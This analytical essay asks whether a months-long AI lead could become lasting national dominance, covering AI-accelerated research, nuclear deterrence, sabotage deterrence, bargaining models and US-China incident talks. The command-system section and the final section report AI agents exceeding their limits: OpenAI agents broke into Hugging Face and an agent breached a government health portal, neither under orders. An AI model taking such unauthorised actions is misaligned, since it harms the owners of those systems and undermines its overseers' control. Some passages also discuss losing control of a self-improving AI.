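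The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found that the code each of its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April, Mythos Preview beat people in 64% of comparisons of decisions about what to do next in AI research, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing research directions well is closer than writing more code to what a self-improving AI would need, since more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

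System cards show that AI models perform unevenly on research tasks. The newest models in the comparison generally beat people who had eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. These tests are also more clearly defined than training a large model.

AI was clearly speeding up AI research in 2026, but the evidence does not establish that the acceleration could sustain itself. If it could not, progress would slow down once chips and staff stopped growing, and a fixed lead in time would mean a shrinking ratio between the leader's capabilities and the follower's. But both chips and staff were growing fast, and the world's stock of AI chips was increasing by about 3.3 times a year.

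#### Spurts and narrow abilities

Progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing power, training would still need half as much as before. A leader could gain a large advantage while progress was fast, then be held back by the other process while its rival caught up.

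Acceleration could also be limited to a few fields. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may speed up sharply in these fields before the rest of the economy. The leader might then have vastly better software but little extra industrial output. This could still matter a great deal in fields such as hacking, where better software is itself a source of power.

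### Could the laggard keep copying?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI made whole economies grow faster and faster. In the paper, a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and initially grows by 2% a year, while another starts with 80 and initially grows by 1.6%. After 40 years, the first produces 500 and the second 222. After 49 years, the first produces 5,000 and the second 370. The second country is 12.5 years behind throughout, but after 49 years it produces less than a tenth as much as the first.

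Forethought calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because the others can combine their economies. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Its own share could reach about 70% if it rose during the transition to advanced AI as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution.

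No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought thinks the leader might accept that expense. Even if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of world output, and at very high growth rates it would soon make up the loss.

Diffusion is the objection that Forethought takes most seriously. Advanced AI would be most useful when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them in Germany. American companies would compete to sell such services, and banning the sales would reduce American income. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated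 effort to stop others from copying. It thinks this effort would most likely take the form of a US-led alliance that extends its export controls.

Copying might become harder once AI does the research. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that there would be no human researchers to leak secrets or recruit as spies, and that a more capable AI could defend itself better against hackers. On this view, a head start of years would certainly let even a small country outgrow the others, and a head start of months might, unless the others attacked it or cut off its trade.

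The argument is strongest for research that stays inside a data centre, because once a company sells access to an AI, rivals can train their own on its outputs. The laggard may still gain less from copying an advance than the leader does from the original. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help most when developers have a lot of computing power. If that continues, a Chinese laboratory with a sixteenth of the American computing power could learn a new method but be unable to make full use of it. But developers may have found such methods because they kept getting more chips, and a laboratory short of chips has more reason to look for methods that need less computing power.

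A leader that kept its best AI to itself would also lose much of the money and experience it could gain from using that AI widely. In Sytsma's model, both routes to dominance without self-improving AI require wide use, either to learn from it or to pay for more chips. Secrecy would therefore be a good strategy only if the leader's AI was already improving itself quickly.

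## Can a lead of months be turned into lasting dominance?

A leader needs time to convert a more capable AI into power over its rival. If that takes longer than its lead, the rival will have an equally capable AI before the leader has finished, and can use it to prepare.

### Two timelines with a six-month lead

Suppose that in month 0 the leader's AI becomes good enough to design a decisive force, and in month 6 the laggard's AI reaches the same level. The laggard then needs three more months to build a defence using that AI. The table compares conversion times of three and 24 months.

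| | Conversion takes 3 months | Conversion takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader has the AI | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Leader's force is ready | Month 3 | Month 24 |
| Laggard has the AI | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Laggard's defence is ready | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Time in which the leader can act unopposed | 6 months | None |

If conversion is fast, the leader is ready before the laggard has the AI, but if conversion is slow, the laggard's defence is ready 15 months before the leader's force.

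The leader's window to act equals its time lead, plus the time the laggard needs to build a defence, minus the time the leader needs to convert its lead. Slow conversion by itself therefore does not rule out dominance. With a six-month lead and a 24-month conversion, the leader gets a window only if the defence takes more than 18 months. If the defence also took 24 months, it would be ready in month 30, and the leader would have six months to act.

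The lagging country may also be able to protect itself without an equally capable AI. Suppose it notices the danger in month 0 and needs a year to hide more of its weapons. It will finish nine months too late if the leader turns its lead into dominance in three months, but a year early if the leader takes 24 months.

To turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance, the leader would have to disarm its rival or stop it from developing AI before the lead ends. Otherwise, the rival would recover.

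### What changes if the leader keeps improving

When the laggard reaches the leader's old level, the leader is six months further on. A defence designed with the older AI might fail against a force designed with the newer AI, if the leader can put its improvements to use quickly enough.

A six-month lead in AI can give a lasting advantage in hacking but a much weaker one in missiles, because missiles take longer to deploy than software. Suppose the leader must settle a missile's design 12 months before it has enough missiles. Those it has in month 24 were then designed with the AI it had in month 12. The laggard's AI reaches that level in month 18, which leaves six months to prepare. If the leader can install a software improvement within a month, the software it uses in month 24 was made with the AI it had in month 23, and the laggard doesn't have AI that good until month 29.

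Better AI could also speed up conversion. If the leader worked twice as fast from month 6, the remaining 18 months of work would take nine, and its force would be ready in month 15. The laggard's defence would still be ready six months earlier.

A laggard does not always need to match the leader. To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage in return, even if its rival outclasses it in everything else. In air combat, however, the side with better aircraft may win nearly every fight, so a laggard can keep losing even as it improves.

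### How much military progress fits into six months?

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case that a short lead could be enough. In *Situational Awareness*, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

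If military technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. For the same lead to equal 20 to 30 years, technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI might advance from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The first superintelligence might then shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them, even before the leading country had deployed it widely.

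The Gulf War is good evidence of how much a technological lead helps in battle, but it is little evidence of how long it takes to turn a new lead into usable weapons, because the coalition had already built its weapons in large numbers. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show how much such a lead would help against a nuclear-armed rival.

A short lead might be decisive even if AI progress is gradual. At several points since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could arguably have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. Companies often lead their competitors by that much, and a country that kept its discoveries secret might too.

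However, acceleration also shortens a country's lead, because its rivals need less time to match the same discoveries. To stay three years ahead while everyone made discoveries ten times as fast, a country would need ten times as many secrets. It could build up that many only if it made a large share of new discoveries itself and kept them from leaking.

### Disarming a nuclear power

China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, so a country that wanted to dominate any of them would face the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to do unacceptable damage in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could remove this ability in three ways. It could destroy the weapons before their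 owner used them, disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

#### Destroying the weapons first

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and the oceans are vast and noisy. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. But according to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Even then, it could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

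AI could help an attacker combine faint signals from many sensors. It could probably help even more to find missiles on trucks, since AI already does well at tasks like finding a known type of vehicle in a huge number of images. The idea that AI could find every weapon at the same moment is speculation.

The attacker needs near-perfect results because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 100 weapons, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. In practice, one flaw in the tracking system could let many weapons escape at once.

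The attacker also cannot test its plan. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nobody could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic trial. A superintelligence might estimate a 99.9% chance of success, but its government could not check the figure without attacking. The defender can cheaply add to the doubt with measures that don't require advanced AI, such as the decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks that Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention.

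#### Shooting down missiles

A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and it can release decoys that are hard to tell from real warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a defence that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could overcome this obstacle by cutting the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford dense networks of satellites and underwater drones to track its rival's weapons, and tens of thousands of interceptors to stop any that survived a first strike. Its rival, still paying the old prices, could not afford to keep up.

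Judging by Pimpale's own numbers, cutting costs to a tenth would be difficult. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend about 50 to 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut manufacturing and material costs by 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies that much of the price of components covers research and testing, which AI could also make cheaper.

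Even a tenfold reduction might not be enough. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so cutting the interceptor's cost tenfold would only make the two equally expensive. He supposes a hundredfold cut, to $100,000, which would make defence much cheaper than attack.

Pimpale's argument is strong for a lead of many years but weak for a lead of months. A country six months behind would get the same savings six months later, while the leader would need years to build and launch its satellites and interceptors.

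#### Disabling the command system

Attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons is the fastest route to lasting dominance, because it relies mostly on software. AI can already break into commercial networks, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. It is not publicly known whether AI could break into a nuclear command system. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most uncertain threat to these systems.

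In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told US senators that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, might produce "a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also says a superintelligence might get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It quotes a report that compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. However, that conquest took about two years, and the Spanish relied on many thousands of local allies and were helped by smallpox.

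Nuclear command systems are much harder targets than a company's servers. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, and Fearon expects countries to isolate theirs more thoroughly as the threat grows. An attacker would also have to practise on a copy of a secret system that it only partly knew.

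Cutting communications does not always prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. The disruption would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired its systems. A successful cyberattack could save the attacker time, but the attacker would still need physical forces for either task.

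### Building enough hardware

An AI could design a new drone in an afternoon, but an army would still need factories and materials to make it, trained people and a plan for using it. Fearon argues that each of these involves many small decisions by people who disagree and do not share everything they know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

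Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove many of these delays. Once AI can control them well, they could build more factories and robots, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. But an economy that grows by 30% a year is only 14% larger after six months. A leader could gain an overwhelming advantage in production this way over several years, but not over a few months unless growth were much faster. Aschenbrenner writes that the leader's economy would far surpass its rival's "within at most a decade".

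The leader might do better to improve weapons it already has. New software for existing drones or missiles could reach the armed forces within weeks. That could give the leader a serious advantage in a conventional war, but the rival would still have its nuclear weapons.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

A leading country able to disarm its rival would still have to attack, or make a threat convincing enough that the rival gives in. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win an AI arms race for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or forcing it into permanent submission by threatening annihilation. They describe such an unprovoked attack as a moral abomination that would break up alliances and could lead to nuclear war.

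Fear of killing millions of people has helped restrain nuclear powers. Pimpale thinks this restraint could weaken, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He cites an estimate that an attack on a country's nuclear forces with such warheads might kill tens of thousands. That estimate is for a successful attack, and the attacker could lose its own cities if the attack failed.

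Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president who was 95% sure would still face a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear retaliation if he attacked. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviets had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. A president might be more willing to attack if he expected China to gain the same power over the United States a few months later.

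A threat might achieve some of the same aims without an attack, but nuclear weapons limit what a stronger country can demand. Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to force it to give up its nuclear weapons.

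A short lead could still settle a smaller dispute. Fearon thinks better targeting might help a country seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Success would be a major gain for the leading country, though far short of world domination.

### Where the two sides disagree

Several formal models of an AI race assume that the winner dominates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first country to control AGI dominates the other in every field and that the loser can't retaliate. Waiting therefore doesn't make a country any safer, and the severity of a possible disaster doesn't affect when it deploys its AI. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, fear of destruction makes each side less willing to strike first. If nuclear weapons still deter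 a country with AGI, the same fear gives the leading country much less reason to rush.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that being slightly ahead in AI is like having the stealth bomber, not like being the only country with the atomic bomb. America's rivals still had aircraft, though slightly worse ones, and he thinks a country two years behind in AI would likewise have slightly worse AI. He points out that nobody won lasting power over other countries by being first with electricity, cars or computers.

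He makes an exception for an extremely fast takeoff, in which one country's AI improves itself from human-level to godlike overnight. But he doubts that anyone could control an AI that changed so quickly. If he is right, a lead of months is most likely to be decisive when the leader is least likely to benefit from it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that a country cannot dominate others with an AI it does not control. They also question whether any single step in capability would be enough for dominance. For example, a country might need AI at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. If each level took a month, the leader would have to be 15 months ahead. With a lead of six months, it would need to gain a level about every 12 days. The leader would also have to stop its rival from stealing the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security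 at level two or three on a common five-level scale, and doubt that the companies could reach level four or five within a few months. A thief would still need the chips and the skill to run and improve the stolen AI. They do not regard these arguments as conclusive.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Colin Kahl questions whether one country would lead in everything that matters. The United States has far more computing power, but China could lead in supplying cheaper AI to other countries and in using AI in factories and machines. He thinks the most plausible outcome is a lasting division in which each country is ahead in some areas. He was describing the competition as it stood then, and a fast intelligence explosion in one country could upset that division.

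| What a decisive lead of months requires | Who expects it | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| A few months' lead becomes an enormous capability gap | Aschenbrenner, if AI improves itself very fast | Alexander, outside an extremely fast takeoff, and Arbel and Tokson |
| The leader keeps the gap long enough to use it | Aschenbrenner, if laboratories become much more secure | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Arbel and Tokson |
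| Better AI brings an advantage in everything that matters | Aschenbrenner | Kahl |
| The leader can remove a nuclear deterrent | Aschenbrenner, and Pimpale for a large lead | Fearon, Lalwani and Winter-Levy |
| People stay in control of the AI | Aschenbrenner, if the leader has time for safety | Alexander, in an extremely fast takeoff, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |

Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree most clearly about nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines, sabotage nuclear forces with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He also expects it to invent methods that nobody can foresee. Fearon objects that if AI may do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it, and it would make little sense to trust even one's own government with it. He accepts that his argument would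 fail if AI could control people's minds.

Lalwani's case is stronger for a gradual change than for a sudden one, because many of the countermeasures he describes take time and the lagging country would have to see the danger coming. He accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion about deterrence. But a disarming strike mostly requires hardware, such as sensors and interceptors, which even a superintelligence probably could not build in large numbers within six months. A lead of months could be decisive if hacking or some unforeseen method made this hardware unnecessary. Nobody can rule that out, but there is little evidence for it.

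### If the lead runs out before conversion

If the leader stays six months ahead, each new capability gives it another chance to turn its advantage into power before the laggard can respond. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, the leader would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once over ten capabilities. That is enough to keep the leader trying and the laggard worried, even though any single attempt would very likely fail.

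The competition may also move from inventing AI to deploying it. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military benefits may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry far more productive. That depends on factories and good organisation as well as the best model, so a country that trails in AI research could still gain the military advantage. Kahl likewise expects a long contest over robots, vehicles and the technical standards that other countries adopt.

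A laggard that expects the leader to threaten its nuclear weapons will probably spend more on protecting them. After the United States left a treaty that limited missile defences, Russia developed new weapons to get around them, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. Pimpale expects countries to react similarly to AI, adding weapons and preparing to launch them at shorter notice, even before anyone has built the systems he describes. The leader would then have to find and stop a larger arsenal than it had planned for, so it would take longer to turn its lead into dominance, and both countries would have a further reason to keep improving their AI.

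## Would the country that is behind attack, sabotage or bargain?

A country that expects to lose the race can attack the leader, sabotage the leader's AI projects, or offer to drop out in return for something it wants. Each of these works best before the leader has a decisive lead, so a country that expects to fall that far behind has reason to act early.

### Why the leader's promises may not be enough

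Suppose two countries divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. Each values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff today, so getting 1 in every period is worth 10 today. If the laggard attacks now, it can expect 0.3 a period from then on, which is worth 3 today. The leader can expect 0.5 a period, and the war destroys the remaining 0.2. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives the laggard 0.4 a period and the leader 0.6.

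The leader cannot bind itself to this division, because no court can hold it to its promise. Once the leader has a decisive lead, the laggard could win only 0.1 a period by fighting, so the leader would have no reason to leave it more than that. The most the leader can credibly offer is everything today and 0.1 a period afterwards, which is worth 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. The laggard would get 3 by attacking, so it attacks. The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can arise even if the two countries agree completely about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later.

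If the laggard could count on a share of 0.25 one period later, the same offer would be worth 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25, and a deal would be possible. A deal requires a later share of at least 0.22. A nuclear arsenal that the leader cannot destroy might secure such a share, because the leader would still have to treat the laggard with some respect. A laggard that trusts its arsenal has much less reason to attack than one that expects AI to make the arsenal useless.

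A sudden jump in the leader's AI capability is more likely to cause a war than gradual gains that leave the laggard just as weak. In the example, the laggard's prospects in a war fall from 3 to 1 in a single period, which is more than the leader can make up for. If they instead fell by 0.5 each period until they reached 1, the leader could keep the peace by giving the laggard 0.75 in the first period, then 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and 0.1 in every period after that.

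A laggard is also less likely to attack if war would be terrible for it now. If fear of nuclear retaliation cut the value of fighting to 0.15 a period, or 1.5 in total, the laggard would accept the offer, which is worth 1.9.

### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of racing say that the first country with superintelligence would dominate the others. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China's government believes this too, it will see an American project that is close to success as a threat to its survival. Attacking the project might then look less dangerous than letting it finish.

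The strike would have to come before the project succeeded. It could be a hack, a conventional attack on data centres and chip factories, or, in the extreme case, an attack with small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think the milder options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker might expect the war to stay limited.

In their view, a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rival does not understand what is at stake, does not know how close the project is to succeeding, or still expects to win. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to race against it. Secrecy is unlikely to last, because a project of this size uses a great deal of electricity, equipment and skilled labour. The remaining case is a race so close that the rival still expects to win, which leaves the leader no time for safety.

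A large lead may not end the race. A country that has lost hope of winning might give up, as a firm might in a patent race, or it might attack, depending on what it expects the winner to do to it. A wider lead can therefore raise the risk of attack even as it makes the leader harder to overtake.

Better security has a similar drawback. The country that is behind can keep up by stealing the leader's research, and force becomes more attractive if it cannot. Aschenbrenner's plan to make American laboratories much more secure would protect the lead, but it would also remove one of China's alternatives to an attack.

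Katzke and Futerman assume, but do not claim to have shown, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. A government that is unsure has less reason to attack. Suppose it thinks that being dominated would be as bad as a ruinous war, and that an attack would stop its rival's project but carry a 30% risk of such a war. It then does better to attack only if it sees more than a 30% chance that the project would give the rival dominance. The danger of an attack would therefore grow as evidence mounted that the lead was decisive.

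#### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman use illustrative numbers to explain their claim that states would hold back if they trusted each other. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. If each state got only 3 when both held back, the chance would have to be more than one in two. The more dangerous racing is, the less certain each state needs to be that the other will hold back.

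A government might build a superintelligence that it thinks could kill everyone because it fears that a rival will build one if it doesn't. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement would change this decision if inspections cut the chance of China building one to below 10%, even though some chance of cheating remained.

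The illustration's weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that trusted its engineers might put it at 12, which would make racing its best choice whatever the other side did. A country with a large lead may be more inclined to think this way, since it has the best chance of finishing first and more time to work on safety. The illustration leaves out this effect because it treats the two states as equals.

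Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would be a smaller problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because building superintelligence would require enormous data centres that other countries can see and that a state could keep separate from its military computers. They accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Developers also use large data centres to sell ordinary AI services, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing.

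### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was Meta's chief AI officer by 2026. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for AI dominance, so a state that foresees this has little to gain by trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

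Sabotage could start with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. A rival would have reason to do this because the leader could lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others.

The race would continue under MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to go on competing to make chips and to use AI in their economies and armed forces. The threat would stop only attempts to gain a monopoly on power, and it has to meet several conditions to work.

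**Seeing the danger in time.** Satellite images can show other countries a data centre but not how capable its AI is. American laboratories may keep their best models in-house for months, and software can improve without any new construction. If AI research sped up sharply, the country that is behind might notice only after the other's lead was decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose spying on rival projects and making data centres more transparent, but they call surveillance of rivals a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one that no technical fix will settle.

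Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and list preparing cyberattacks on data centres among the "tame" technical problems. But the threat of sabotage deters the leader only if it believes that its rival will probably both notice the project and stop it. Suppose the leader values success at 10 and loses 5 if sabotage stops the project. It will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above two-thirds. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing in time and its sabotage then has an 80% chance of working, the chance of being stopped is only 64%, so the leader goes ahead.

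The United States also has several leading laboratories with similar capabilities. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of disabling each of three laboratories has only a 51% chance of disabling all three. Copies of a model and the knowledge of how to build it can survive the loss of a data centre, so sabotage mostly delays the leader. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine, the country that was behind is now three months ahead, and the former leader has reason to sabotage it in turn.

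**Keeping the conflict small.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states say clearly in advance which steps would bring which response, and that they build data centres far from cities. This would make a strike less deadly and a misunderstanding less likely, but an attacker still would not know how the American public would react to missiles landing in Texas. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat so terrible that neither side wants to carry it out. A cyberattack on a data centre is far milder, so the leading country may be willing to risk one and the country behind may be more willing to launch one. Frequent sabotage could then replace deterrence.

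In the historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give, as in the American debates of the 1940s, the stronger side considered striking. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A laggard would have more reason to fear retaliation, because it would be attacking a stronger country. These cases show that governments take the idea of an early strike seriously, but they are poor evidence that a laggard would carry one out.

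### Trading technology for restraint

The country that is behind might agree to give up the most dangerous technology if it got something valuable in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a deal in which the leader offers other technology in exchange.

In the model, each of two states can do research in each period, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the breakthrough that ends the race, which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the capability gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

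The country that is behind gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new technology.

Whether the states accept a bargain depends on the gap between them. In one example, research has a 40% chance of success in each period, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and losing lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period.

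| How far the laggard is behind | Does the laggard want the deal? | Does the leader want the deal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

A country that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader has so little to fear that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. The country that is behind keeps racing anyway, because each discovery is useful even if it will probably come second.

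A deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large only when the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If such discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a deal. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap. When accidents are harmful enough, a leader may share its technology however far ahead it is, just to keep the laggard from experimenting. Lower stakes do not always make a deal more likely. In the example, if the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap, but the leader would never offer it.

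#### Why money is a poor substitute

Paying the laggard cash to stop its research runs into the commitment problem. A laggard that does no research falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes, until it can no longer resume the race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would break the deal before then. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. If both reason this way, they never make the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

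Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. In the earlier example, this protects the laggard's later share. Stafford and Trager find that technology can work where money fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away.

Some deals can hold even if one side can cheat in secret. The country that is behind might do secret research while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It gains little from this if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are so likely or harmful that secret research is not worth the risk.

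#### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to countries without the bomb. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. Some were close to being able to build a bomb, so the superpowers had reason to listen. The final treaty promised countries without the bomb access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

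It is uncertain how much the exchange contributed. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but that countries joining the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. The treaty is also a weak precedent for a deal between the United States and China, because the United States and the Soviet Union offered it to other countries while continuing to race each other.

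The model leaves out the possibility of an attack. A laggard that takes the deal accepts that the leader will reach the breakthrough first and assumes it can tolerate the result. If it expected the leader to use the breakthrough to disarm it, it would have little reason to accept a steady supply of older technology in return.

Such a deal would also be hard to arrange for AI, because a model that writes good software can help build a better model or attack a network. An American promise to share older methods is worth less to Chinese companies as long as they can learn a great deal by copying the outputs of American models.

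### What happens in simulated races

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about an AI race, teams act as governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and how to treat one another. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published an analysis in 2024, based on what the organisers had seen in 43 games over four years.

Katzke and Futerman cite a finding that the runners-up regularly end up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a state that is behind would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty already protected its autonomy after the leader deployed its AI. This is close to the commitment problem, because the state that is behind wants a guarantee about how the leader will behave once it is dominant, and the leader finds that guarantee the hardest to give.

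The exercise is useful for discovering what people might try, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a war would be, partly because "regularly" doesn't give a rate. Players also risk nothing by starting a war and may prefer a dramatic ending to a dull one. They know the game is about an AI race, and the rules fix in advance how powerful AI can become. A real government would spend months arguing about a decision that players make in an afternoon, and would know much less about its rival's progress.

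### Talks between the United States and China

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. A few days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

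*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese official statements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American term does not mean that the talks are about systems far more capable than people.

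#### The incident channel

The planned US-China AI incident channel could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering it, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American agent broke into a Chinese government network without orders, Beijing would have to decide whether the breach was an accident or an act of war. A prompt warning from Washington would make that decision easier.

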